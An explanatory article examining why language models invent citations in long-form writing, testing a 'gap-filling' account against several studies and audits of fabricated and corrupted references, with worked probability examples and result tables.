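# Why language models invent citations in long-form writing, and how far gap-filling explains it

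## What is a fabricated citation, and what does the gap-filling account claim?

A fabricated citation is a reference to a work that does not exist. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often produce them when people ask for literature reviews, reports or reading lists. Researchers count them among hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. A common explanation, called gap-filling, is that a model lacking a specific fact supplies a typical one instead.

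In the *Nature* feature *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) annotate a fabricated reference that an AI model generated in a 2025 study. The reference ends with a DOI, the identifier that publishers assign to an article so that readers can find it.

| Field | What the reference gives | How it relates to real publications |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Schleider, J. L., Abel, M. R., & Weisz, J. R. | Schleider has published on single-session interventions for teenagers; the other two have published with her |
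| Year | 2022 | Fits the volume number |
| Title | Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions | Shares words with titles of the authors' real papers |
| Journal | Annual Review of Clinical Psychology | A real journal in the right field |
| Volume and pages | 18, 351–378 | Plausible for that journal and year |
| DOI | Begins 10.1146/annurev-clinpsy | Begins like the journal's real DOIs but leads to no publication |

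A psychologist who knew this field could easily mistake the reference for a paper she had missed. Every element is the right type and several are real, but the article does not exist.

### Three kinds of citation error

Citations can also go wrong when the cited work is real. A corrupted citation refers to a real work but gets one or more details wrong, such as the authors, the year or the DOI. Naddaf and Quill describe the case of Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, who was notified that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named Nature as the journal, and the DOI did not lead to his preprint. A co-author of the dental paper traced the reference to a chatbot's suggestion. A misattributed citation attaches a claim to a real work that does not support it. This error is harder to spot because the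 reference itself is correct.

The border between corrupted and fabricated citations is blurry. Many false references combine fragments of several real publications, and Joe Shockman, whose company sells a tool for checking references, calls these "Frankenstein" citations. A reference might take its author names from one paper, most of its title from another and its DOI from a third. Researchers have to decide how many details must be wrong before a reference no longer points to any work, and studies that use different thresholds will report different rates of fabrication for the same output.

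A study's results also depend on which errors it counts. Naddaf and Quill describe an experiment in which researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write six literature reviews on three mental-health disorders, then checked all 176 references. Nearly 20% were fabricated, and 45% of the rest contained errors, most often in the DOI. Fewer than half were therefore both real and correct, and corrupted references outnumbered fabricated ones by almost two to one. Human authors often corrupted or misattributed citations long before chatbots existed, so either error in a published paper is not by itself evidence of chatbot use.

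Citations are useful for studying hallucination because anyone can check whether a cited work exists. For this reason, *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2024) treats references as the field's "model organism". Other statements are harder to verify. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, counts all unverifiable claims as hallucinations but acknowledges that others disagree. References are less often a problem, but some are still hard to verify. When Nature's reporters checked 100 suspect publications by hand, they could not reach a decision on 13, in some cases because the publications cited regional journals in languages other than English. Misattribution is harder to check because someone has to read the cited work and judge whether it supports the claim.

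### How training produces the text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, written $p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It does not always pick the most likely token, so the same request can give different answers. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* explains that a setting called temperature controls how readily the software picks less likely tokens.

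Those probabilities come first from pretraining. Developers run the model over trillions of tokens, largely from the web, and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the token that came next. This step does not label sentences as true or false. A model can lower its prediction error both by reproducing a particular reference exactly and by learning the general format of references, such as surnames before initials, a year in brackets, and page numbers in ascending order.

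Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers, and usually on human judgements about which answers are better. This changes how the model responds to questions, including whether it attempts an answer or abstains. Abstention means declining to answer or giving fewer items than the user requested.

A model's parametric memory is what it can reproduce from its weights alone, without search or supplied documents. The weights do not hold a separate record for every article. The model may reproduce the details of a much-cited paper exactly, while an obscure one may have left little more than a slight tendency towards certain names and topics. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, argue that for this reason factual errors are not bugs in the usual sense. The software runs as its developers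 intended, and mistakes are bound to occur where some content fits poorly with the general patterns learned in training.

### From confabulation to gap-filling

The gap-filling account borrowed its vocabulary from neurology. In the nineteenth century, the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff observed that many alcoholic patients with amnesia described in detail events that had never happened. Physicians soon called these descriptions confabulations and, as Schnider (2003) recounts, distinguished several forms. Some patients told elaborate, fantastic stories. Others invented answers only when questioned, as if to avoid the embarrassment of not remembering, and in 1901 Karl Bonhoeffer called this type confabulation of embarrassment. According to the review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, the invented material often consists of real memories moved to the wrong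 time.

A patient with frontal brain damage, whom *Stranger than Fiction* calls Henry, illustrates gap-filling. He correctly says that he is married with four children, but when asked how long he has been married, he says four months, although it has been 30 years. Asked how he can have four children after four months of marriage, he says they are adopted, which is also false. He fills the gaps in his memory with guesses that fit the rest, without intending to deceive.

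After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several writers thought that "confabulation" described chatbot errors better than "hallucination" did. Benj Edwards, a journalist at Ars Technica, argued for the term in April 2023. Pantsar and Fabry quote a passage in which he concedes that ChatGPT does not work like a human brain but finds "a creative gap-filling principle at work" in both. Willison, in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them, not debate linguistics*, recommended Edwards's article and used both words, "hallucinate or confabulate", for the same behaviour. Benning (2023), in *“Confabulating” instead of “hallucinating” in ChatGPT and generative AI errors*, argued that a hallucination is a sensory experience and therefore the wrong comparison for a text that contains invented references.

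The gap-filling account is more useful when the gap is defined by what the model has stored, not by what was in its training data. Edwards located the gap in the training data, writing that the chatbot reaches for information that its data set does not contain. That is too narrow, because a fact can appear in the training data, perhaps once or in several conflicting versions, and still leave nothing in the weights that the model can reproduce.

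Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, makes a different point about confabulations. In a talk in Toronto he said "they are exactly what people do, we do it all the time". The transcription comes from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom Hinton then used as his example of a human confabulator. Marcus calls the attack misguided in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*. In this remark Hinton treats invention as a normal part of memory, in people as in machines, but he does not say when it should occur, so his claim is much harder to test than Edwards's.

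Neurologists dispute gap-filling even as an account of human confabulation. The American Psychiatric Association's 1994 diagnostic manual included it in the definition of confabulation, and Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996) tested it in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*. They asked amnesic patients 30 questions, 15 of them about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?". Nobody can remember something that never existed, so each fake question guaranteed a gap. On average, healthy controls answered 0.8 fake questions, patients who acted on their confabulations answered 3.2, and the other amnesic patients answered 1.1. The differences were not statistically significant, but only five patients who acted on their confabulations took the test, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Nine of the fifteen patients tested answered no fake questions,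 so a gap alone is not enough to make a person invent something. Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012) used the test again in *Forms of confabulation* and found that patients who answered more fake questions also gave more false answers on a separate confabulation questionnaire (a correlation of 0.69). Patients who acted on their false memories again did not clearly differ from the others. The correlation is weaker support for gap-filling than it looks, because Nahum and colleagues also counted answers to the fake questions as confabulations, so they were partly correlating two measures of the same behaviour. Among later reviews, *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* allows that gap-filling explains some of the confabulations patients produce in conversation, while *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* considers the hypothesis disconfirmed,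 since patients do not confabulate about everything they have forgotten.

Pantsar and Fabry object to comparing chatbots with people who confabulate. A person who confabulates a memory seems to remember an episode from their own life, but a chatbot, as far as anyone can tell, has no such episodes to remember. People also confabulate partly to make sense of themselves and their situation, and Pantsar and Fabry find no evidence that chatbots do this. They reject "hallucination" on similar grounds. They also reject "bullshit", the label some philosophers prefer, following Harry Frankfurt's use of the word for speech made without regard for the truth.

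These objections count against the psychological claims, but not against the statistical claim that models produce typical material where specific material is missing. The statistical claim doesn't require a model to feel embarrassment or have a personal past. "Bullshit" is not a competing explanation, because it describes how a model's output relates to truth in general, including when the answers are correct. Unlike the gap-filling account, it doesn't indicate where false answers will occur.

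### The account as six predictions

The gap-filling account claims that when a text calls for a specific fact, the model reproduces it if its parametric memory contains it, and otherwise supplies what would typically stand in that position. The account assumes that the model will write something there and does not explain why it doesn't abstain. That needs a separate explanation, because the amnesic patients who left every fake question unanswered show that gaps in memory don't always lead to invented answers.

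The account also risks being circular. If the only evidence of a gap is the error itself, every error confirms the account and nothing could refute it. A fair test needs independent evidence of what the model has stored, such as how often the fact appears in the training data or whether the model gives it correctly when asked directly. Given such evidence, the account makes six predictions.

1. Errors rise where coverage is thin. Coverage means how often and how consistently a fact appeared in the training data. A request for papers on depression should bring back fewer fabricated citations than the same request about a rare disorder. The limiting case is the singleton, a fact that appears exactly once in the training data.

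2. Errors rise when a user requests more than the model has stored. If a model can reproduce ten papers on a topic and the user asks for thirty, it must either stop early or invent the other twenty. What matters here is demand relative to supply. A long answer on a richly covered subject should stay accurate, and if it does not, length must do harm in some other way.

3. Inventions resemble typical items. A fabricated citation should have authors who publish in the field, a journal that prints such work and a title made of the field's usual words, much like the Schleider reference. This is a weak test, since almost any theory on which a model imitates its training text would predict the same. Bizarre or random inventions would still count against the account.

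4. Inventions vary between repeated runs, while recalled facts recur. A stored fact should concentrate the probability on one continuation. A gap should spread it over many typical ones, and repeated sampling will then pick different ones. The account has to allow an exception: where one filler is far more typical than all the others, the same invention should come back every time.

5. Supplying the missing information removes the errors. If a user pastes the correct reference or the full article into the request, the gap has gone and the error should go with it. A model that still misreports an article contained in its own input has failed at something else, such as reading or summarising.

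6. Errors are rare where the model has the fact. This is the riskiest of the six. Suppose that a model names the authors of a paper correctly whenever somebody asks for them directly, and then gets them wrong in the reference list of a long review. The fact was in parametric memory all along, so a gap cannot explain the mistake. If such cases turn out to be common, gap-filling covers only part of the problem, however well the other five predictions do.

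## How does a model produce a reference that does not exist?

Without a search tool, a language model writes a reference one token at a time, like any other text, and does not look up a paper. This process therefore produces a reference whether or not the model has a suitable paper in its parametric memory.

### One reference, token by token

The following example is a constructed one, with a made-up reference and made-up probabilities. A user asks a model for a paper on memory problems in nurses who work nights. In training the model has picked up the usual vocabulary of this research and the names of some researchers and journals, but it can't reproduce any particular paper. It answers:

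> Larsen, K. (2019). Sleep loss and working memory in night-shift nurses. *Journal of Sleep Research*, 28(4).

A DOI follows. The table shows the model's probabilities at some of the steps. For simplicity, each row treats a name, word or number as one token, though real software often splits them into several.

| Next piece of text | Likeliest continuations | What settles the choice |
|---|---|---|
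| First author's surname | Larsen 6%, Haddad 5%, Chen 5%, then thousands of others | Nothing specific |
| Punctuation after the surname | Comma 99% | Format |
| Initial | K 12%, M 11%, A 10% | Nothing specific |
| Opening bracket before the year | 98% | Format |
| Year | 2019 14%, 2018 13%, 2020 13% | Nothing specific |
| First word of the title | Sleep 20%, Effects 13%, Shift 12% | The topic, loosely |
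| Journal | Journal of Sleep Research 25%, Sleep 18% | The topic, loosely |
| Volume | 28 90% | The journal and year |
| Start of the DOI | 10.1111/jsr 95% | The journal |
| Each remaining digit of the DOI | Often 10% to 20% | Nothing specific |

A model can predict a reference's format with near certainty because references in the training data follow a few fixed patterns. In practice, models reproduce the format well. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, collected 636 references from ChatGPT, all in American Psychological Association style, whether or not the work existed. The real and fabricated references had the same kinds of minor formatting errors. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked nine models for references in eight citation styles. The error rate in any field differed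 by less than four percentage points between styles, and no difference was statistically significant.

The other steps have no such pattern to settle them. "Larsen" is the most likely surname in the example, but its probability is only 6%. The software has to pick something, and its pick becomes part of the text that the model continues. Later choices then fit the earlier ones. Volume 28 is nearly certain once the journal and year are in place, just as the volume number in the Schleider reference matched its year. The finished reference therefore looks coherent, and readers can't tell from the text that the surname had a far lower probability than the comma, which had 99%.

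### Plausible fields, wrong whole

A reference is correct only if all its fields belong to the same paper. Suppose that a model gets each of five fields right 80% of the time and that an error in one field makes errors in the others no more likely. The chance that the whole reference is right is then

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33.$$

A single field is correct four times out of five, but two references in three contain at least one error.

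A model can easily combine real parts into a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Suppose the literature on night-shift nurses consists of 300 papers published in 10 journals over 20 years, and their first authors have 200 different surnames. There are 40,000 possible combinations of surname, journal and year, and at most 300 of them belong to a real paper. If a model picked a surname, journal and year from these separately and at random, the combination would match a real paper less than 1% of the time, even without considering the title.

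Real models do better than independent picks would allow, because correct fields tend to occur together. Chen and colleagues generated about 108,000 references on 50 computer science topics without search. They checked each field against OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, and settled doubtful cases with a second model that could search the web. When they asked for five references at a time, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got these shares right:

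| Field | Correct |
|---|---|
| Authors | 16.0% |
| Title | 45.8% |
| Year | 43.0% |
| Journal or conference | 39.8% |
| DOI | 54.9% |
| All fields | 10.5% |

Multiplying the five separate rates gives 0.7%, so fully correct references were about fifteen times as common as they would be if the fields were independent. The ratio is at least eight for each of the other eight models. Some of this excess comes from the checking method, because a reference that matches no paper is unlikely to score in any field. But it also fits the gap-filling account, in which a model either has a paper in memory and gets most of its details right, or lacks it and assembles the reference from typical parts. The assumption that fields are independent fits the second case much better than the first.

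### Why choosing the likeliest token doesn't help

Software can switch off the randomness and always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. In the constructed example, "Larsen" leads at only 6%, and greedy decoding selects it just as it would at 99%. The model then writes the same reference every time, but the reference is still invented because greedy decoding adds no information about real papers.

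It can even miss a paper that the model does have. Suppose that the model has stored one suitable paper, by Haddad. At the first step "Haddad" has a probability of 5%, but once that name is in place every later field is nearly certain, and the complete reference has a probability of about 4%. The Larsen reference starts slightly ahead and then has to pass through one uncertain choice after another. With the initial at 12%, the year at 14% and this exact title at, say, 1%, its probability is already down to

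$$0.06 \times 0.12 \times 0.14 \times 0.01 \approx 0.00001.$$

Greedy decoding writes the invented reference even though the real one, as a whole, is about 4,000 times as probable, because it compares only the options for the next token, where "Larsen" is one point ahead. An error of this kind would count against the gap-filling account, since the model had the paper.

In a later experiment, Chen and colleagues ran the same Qwen model on ten of their topics using greedy decoding, which switches off random sampling. Even without that randomness, the model got only 17.5% of author lists right, compared with 76.3% of titles. Author lists were also the field that all nine models most often got wrong. The ten topics may have been easier or harder than the full set, so these results don't show whether greedy decoding is better or worse than random sampling.

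### How often models do this

In one of the first careful counts of invented citations, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short literature reviews in April 2023. The topics were the sort that first-year students choose, such as the purpose of Stonehenge or the effects of Brexit on the British economy. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of the works it cited, and GPT-4 invented 18%. Both models did badly with chapters in edited books, fabricating 70% of those they cited.

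Newer models still invent references. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that when researchers questioned ChatGPT about the clinical guidelines of American orthopaedic surgeons, 195 of its 2,736 references (7.1%) were fabricated and fewer than half were correct in every detail. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) repeatedly got wrong authors, extra words in titles and invalid DOIs from ChatGPT 5, but could not get it to invent a whole paper. They expect wholly invented papers to disappear, though the orthopaedic results suggest this hadn't happened yet. The three studies used different topics and prompts, so the drop from 55% to 7% is not a measured trend.

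A larger audit from 2026 gave ten models the same test. They were mostly the smaller commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral, and none could search the web. The prompts covered 101 topics in four fields, each with two wordings and three runs. The models had to list at least eight papers and were told to cite only those they were confident existed. This produced 69,557 citations. A program compared each one with three scholarly databases and scored the closest match out of 100, counting scores of 80 or more as confirmed and everything else as hallucinated. The last column of the table shows the results if scores from 65 to 79, which the audit calls "probable" matches, also count as real.

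| Model | Citations | Hallucinated, strict count | Hallucinated, looser count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
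| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The audit's headline range of fabrication rates, 11.4% to 56.8%, comes from a strict count that treats probable matches as fabricated. The looser count, which treats them as real, is probably closer to the truth, because 71 of the 75 probable matches checked were real works. Most citations in this group therefore have corrupted details at worst. The looser count lowers the combined rate for all ten models from 41.7% to 17.4% and narrows the range to between 9.3% and 23.8%. It also moves Llama 4 Maverick from fourth place to second and puts Kimi K2.5 last instead of Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini ranks first on either count, but it gave fewer than half as many references as most of the others, so part of its lead may come from leaving out less certain references.

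The rate also varied by field. On the strict count, it was 26.6% for language processing and AI, 39.4% for biomedicine, 41.8% for climate and environmental science, and 50.1% for structural engineering. This order fits the idea that models are most accurate about the literature that is most freely available online, but the audit did not measure how much of each field was in the training data.

The results for the two prompt wordings are harder to interpret. The audit gives hallucination rates of 55.0% for prompts requesting the most important and influential papers on a topic and 74.1% for prompts requesting significant advances from 2020 to 2025. These can't both be right on the strict count, because the overall rate is about 42% and would have to lie between them if every citation came from one wording or the other. The two figures must rest on a different subset of citations or a different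 way of counting, and the audit doesn't explain which. The size of the gap is also doubtful. For the same comparison, the audit reports a Cramér's V, a measure of association between 0 and 1, of 0.115. If the two wordings produced similar numbers of citations, that corresponds to a gap of about 11 percentage points, not 19.

The direction of the effect is more certain, because all ten models in the audit did worse when the prompt asked for recent work. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they tested 13 models, two of them also in the audit, on 40 areas of computer science. Among references that the models dated to 2000, 27.6% were invalid, and the share rose steadily to 98.8% for those dated 2025. This measurement is slightly different, because a model may have made up the year too. A model that favours recent years when it invents a reference would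 produce the same curve. That explanation doesn't apply to the audit, where the user's request set the period. Recent papers have had less time to collect citations, and those published after a model's training data ends can't be in its memory.

The audit also included a control in which the prompt told the models to explain a topic without citing any papers or authors. None of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation, and the audit concludes that models invent references only because users request them. The control can't support that conclusion, because it shows only that the models followed the instruction. It doesn't show what they would do if a prompt didn't mention citations.

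### Do the inventions look typical?

Under Prediction 3, invented references should resemble typical ones, and in outline they do. Every work cited in Walters and Wilder's reviews was at least broadly relevant to the topic. Only 2% of the fabricated articles named a journal that doesn't exist, and none of the fabricated books named a made-up publisher. Book chapters were the exception, as more than half of those GPT-3.5 fabricated were attributed to books that didn't exist either. This may be because a journal's name recurs in thousands of references, while a single edited book is often nearly as obscure as its chapters.

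The constructed example suggests that next-token prediction can produce both real and invented references without treating references specially. A model reproduces a reference correctly when training has made each correct token nearly certain, as with the Haddad paper, and invents one when it hasn't. This explanation is simpler than the one Walters and Wilder propose. They doubt that prediction alone can explain their results, because one might then expect all of ChatGPT's references to be wrong, and they suggest that perhaps the software recognises references and copies them in some special way.

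The audit's conclusion is that models mostly distort real references and seldom invent new ones. It sorts the hallucinated citations by their match scores:

| Category | Match score | Share of hallucinated citations |
|---|---|---|
| Probably real | 65–79 | 58.3% |
| Near miss | 50–64 | 31% |
| Distant chimera | 30–49 | 4.7% |
| Outright fabrication | Below 30 | 6.0% |

On these figures, only about 2.5% of all the citations were outright fabrications. The first category supports the conclusion, since nearly all the works checked in it exist. The near misses don't clearly support it, because the databases contain so many papers that a title made from a field's usual words will resemble some real title by accident. "Sleep loss and working memory in night-shift nurses" would probably score well against several real titles, even though it wasn't based on any particular paper. A middling score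 could therefore come from either a distorted memory of one paper or a new combination of common phrases.

The false references that reach published papers look quite different. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and listed 100 false references from 53 of them. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classed 66 of these references as total fabrications and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Four had working identifiers that led to unrelated papers, two contained unfilled placeholders such as "Firstname Lastname", and one had a plausible but non-existent title by an author who may be real.

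The difference between 66% and 6% could come from how the references were found and classified, so it does not show that the models behind the NeurIPS papers behaved differently. GPTZero looked for references that it could not find anywhere, which favours complete inventions over slightly altered titles. Ansari coded the list alone and applied the main category, total fabrication, loosely. A total fabrication is supposed to share nothing with any real work, including its venue, yet the examples cite a real engineering journal and two real conferences. The audit might have classified some of the same references as near misses.

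Language models may not have produced every untraceable reference. Such references appeared in papers before ChatGPT existed, and Xu and colleagues describe a 2022 security paper that cites a conference talk missing from the conference's complete proceedings. But they have become more common since. Xu and colleagues found at least one invalid reference in 1.61% of the 2025 papers they examined, compared with an average of 0.89% from 2020 to 2024. Bienz and colleagues checked four high-performance computing conferences and found no references to non-existent titles in 2021 and 38 in 2025. Language models are the most likely source of most of the increase, though neither study could prove that a model produced any given reference.

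One reference in Ansari's examples lists nine power engineers who did publish a paper together in 2020, but gives the wrong title, volume, issue and pages. Another names a real paper on testing how models reason, but leaves out two of its authors, adds a well-known researcher who didn't work on it and assigns it to the wrong conference. If a model wrote both references, it kept some details of a specific paper each time and filled in the rest.

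Gap-filling can explain why some invented references have working identifiers that lead to the wrong paper. Preprint servers often number papers by month and order of arrival, so almost any plausible number belongs to some paper, and a model that supplies a typical number will produce many working links to preprints by chance. DOIs are usually less tightly packed, and an invented one, like the DOI in the Schleider reference, often leads nowhere. This is a more ordinary explanation than deliberate deception, which the working links resemble, and Ansari describes the combined errors as a strategy that anticipates how people check references. Ansari also stresses that all 100 references showed more than one kind of failure, but this follows from the method, which gave every reference both a primary and a secondary category.

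Some invented references use material that isn't typical of their field. One of the NeurIPS references is by "John Smith and Jane Doe", and Xu and colleagues found another, on watermarking source code, by "Alex Brown and James Wilson". These are stock names that a specialist wouldn't associate with the field. A model can also take material from the prompt. Every reference that Grok 4 gave on artificial intelligence was invalid, and Xu and colleagues found that the model had assembled most of them from the example papers in the prompt. The gap-filling account can accommodate both cases if a model falls back on more general patterns, or on nearby text, when it has nothing specific to the field. But the account becomes harder to test as it allows more sources of material, because fewer invented references could count as evidence against it.

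Invented references also tend to be simpler than real ones. A simple classifier in the 2026 audit learned to recognise hallucinated citations from their text alone. Given one hallucinated and one confirmed citation, it would pick out the hallucinated one about 88% of the time, or 83% for a model whose output it had not seen in training. Hallucinated citations had fewer authors on average (1.81 against 2.07), and only 5% of them included "et al.", compared with 22% of the confirmed ones. Prediction 3 therefore holds in a modest form, since invented references share the outward features of real ones but are plainer.

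### Do the inventions change from run to run?

Prediction 4 is a better test, because the theory that models merely imitate the look of references doesn't predict which ones should recur. The 2026 audit compared different models' answers to the same prompt. Of the titles that only one model gave, 16.5% matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of those that two models gave and 95.6% of those that three or more gave. The same pattern appeared across three runs of the same model. Of the titles that came up once, 28.6% matched a real work, compared with 88.9% of those that came up at least twice.

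Xu and colleagues found the same with a mostly different set of models and a different method of checking. They measured how consistently a reference returns when the same prompt is repeated. Valid references averaged up to 0.58 in the most stable model, while invalid ones never averaged more than 0.23. The titles that returned most often belonged to famous papers, such as the U-Net paper, which describes a method for analysing medical images. Both studies therefore support prediction 4.

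The audit's figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because they come from comparing titles as text and use the strict count. Suppose that three models cite the same obscure paper but each gets a different word of the title wrong. The audit would record three titles that no other model gave, and would fail to confirm some or all of them. The 16.5% is therefore too low as an estimate of the share of these works that exist, though this is unlikely to account for the whole difference between 16.5% and 95.6%.

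Agreement between different models is better evidence that a reference exists than agreement between runs of one model. With greedy decoding, a single model repeats an invented reference as consistently as a memorized one, and at low temperatures it does so nearly as consistently. Different models have different weights, so they are less likely to all produce the same invented reference when it depends on small differences in probability. However, they share much of their training data, so several models may have memorized the same false reference if it has spread online.

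One of the NeurIPS references cites a nonexistent paper called "Neuralrgb-d", supposedly from a 2022 computer vision conference. Ansari found the identical reference in an early version of an unrelated preprint, whose authors later corrected it, and suggests that a language model learned it from there. The NeurIPS authors could also have copied it from the preprint. If a model did learn it, the model was reproducing an error from its training data rather than filling a gap.

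## Does fabrication rise where the training data is thin?

Prediction 1 is that a model invents more references on obscure subjects than on well-known ones. The differences between fields in the 2026 audit fit this, but structural engineering differs from AI research in much more than the size of its literature. A more direct test compares topics within one discipline that differ only in how much researchers have published on them.

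### Three disorders, one model

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. This is the GPT-4o experiment with 176 references that Naddaf and Quill describe. The researchers chose major depression, which has an enormous literature; binge eating disorder, which has a moderate one; and body dysmorphic disorder, an understudied condition in which people fixate on slight or imagined flaws in their appearance. For each disorder, they asked for a general review and a specialised one on digital treatments such as apps and online programmes, each about 2,000 words long with at least 20 citations. Before calling a reference fabricated, they searched several databases and checked the journal issue where it should have appeared.

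| Disorder | Fabricated, general review | Fabricated, specialised review | Fabricated, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |

GPT-4o fabricated almost the same share of references for the two less-studied disorders, but only 29% of its real references for body dysmorphic disorder were free of errors, compared with 60% for binge eating disorder and 64% for depression. (The paper's abstract misprints the 29% as 59%.) If fabricated and corrupted references both count as wrong, GPT-4o got 60% of its references right on depression, 43% on binge eating disorder and 21% on body dysmorphic disorder, which is the order given by Prediction 1.

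The evidence is weaker than the published statistics suggest. Linardon and colleagues report a P value of .001 for the difference in fabrication between disorders, but their test treats the 176 references as independent, even though they came from just six reviews. GPT-4o also answered each prompt only once, and a second run might have produced different rates. The two depression reviews had the lowest fabrication rates of the six. If each review counts as one observation, that would happen one time in 15 even if the disorder made no difference.

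The specialised reviews should have done worse, because fewer papers deal with digital treatments for a disorder than with the disorder as a whole. Overall, 24% of their references were fabricated, against 17% for the general reviews, but the difference was not statistically significant. The specialised reviews did much worse for binge eating disorder but better for body dysmorphic disorder. Linardon and colleagues also cite an earlier test of Google's Bard, in which none of ten references on a broad psychiatric topic was accurate, while all five on a narrow topic matched real papers except for the listed authors. A narrow question is therefore not always thinly covered in the training data, since it may happen to concern a few papers that the model has stored.

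Of the 33 fabricated references in the experiment that included a DOI, 21 had one that worked but led to an unrelated article. Invented DOIs evidently lead to real articles more often than the Schleider example suggests, so a working link is poor evidence that a reference is genuine.

### Famous and obscure papers

Comparing individual papers is a more direct test than comparing topics, because each topic's literature contains both famous and obscure papers. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and looked up all 100 answers in Google Scholar. Fifteen were correct in every detail, 68 matched a real paper but contained errors, and 17 matched nothing. Niimi then used each paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often its reference appeared in the training data.

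To measure how close a generated reference came to the correct one, Niimi converted both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculated their similarity, which is close to 1 for near-identical texts. Among 81 references to real papers, similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. The fitted line is

$$\text{similarity} \approx 0.129 + 0.088 \ln(\text{citations}),$$

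so a paper with ten times as many citations scored about 0.2 higher. This score is a lenient measure of accuracy. One reference reached 0.80 despite having invented co-authors and the wrong venue, volume and pages.

Niimi also reports that GPT-4.1 begins to recall papers at about 90 citations and reproduces them almost word for word above 1,248, but neither threshold is firm. The lower one is where a fitted curve passes halfway between the worst and best scores in the sample, so it would move if the worst score were different. The upper one is the citation count of the least-cited paper in a group of nearly perfect references, and GPT-4.1 still made errors on some papers above it. For example, it gave the wrong year, venue and pages for the paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, which had 12,218 citations. About half the sample had more than 818 citations, but only 15 references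 in the whole sample were fully correct, so at least two-thirds of the references in the more-cited half contained an error.

A second comparison probably exaggerates the effect of citation count on accuracy. Niimi split all 100 references at the median citation count and scored each one 2 if it was fully correct, 1 if it was partly correct and 0 if it was invented. The more-cited group averaged 1.245 and the less-cited group 0.725. But the 17 invented references presumably counted as having no citations and went into the less-cited group. If so, the real papers in that group averaged about 1.09, and most of the gap disappears. Because an invented paper has no citations to count, the data also can't support the summary in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) that papers with fewer than about 100 citations were mostly hallucinated.

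The errors within partly correct references are more informative. Titles and first authors became more accurate as a paper's citation count rose, starting at fairly low counts. Co-authors and journals improved only from around 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers stayed unreliable even for famous papers. This fits prediction 1 for individual details, because blogs and lecture notes often mention a paper's title and first author but rarely its page numbers.

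The year was an exception, because its accuracy was unrelated to citation count. Niimi suggests that GPT-4.1 supplies a typical year for the topic, which would be gap-filling in a single field. A simpler explanation is that Niimi asked for recent papers and included a template with the year already filled in as 2023. GPT-4.1 gave 2023 in all four faulty references that Niimi prints as representative errors, although the real papers date from 2020 to 2022.

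High coverage can also cause errors when several well-known works resemble each other. Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and both are among the most cited papers in AI. GPT-4.1 produced a reference that credited Goodfellow's team with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which is the title of neither paper. Niimi calls this memory interference. This is why the definition of coverage includes consistency, since many near-identical versions of a title may be harder to reproduce exactly than one version repeated less often.

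### Forty fields of computer science

Xu and colleagues tested far more references, about 332,000 from 13 models, and counted a reference as invalid if they found no work with a closely matching title. Averaged over the models, the invalid share ranged from 28.8% in computation and language to 80.2% in digital libraries, the study of online collections and catalogues. Research on language processing is unusually well represented online, so the low share in that field fits prediction 1.

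The order of the other fields fits less well:

| Field | Invalid references |
|---|---|
| Computation and language | 28.8% |
| Data structures and algorithms | 29.8% |
| Computational complexity | 32.2% |
| Computer vision | 33.6% |
| Machine learning | 41.9% |
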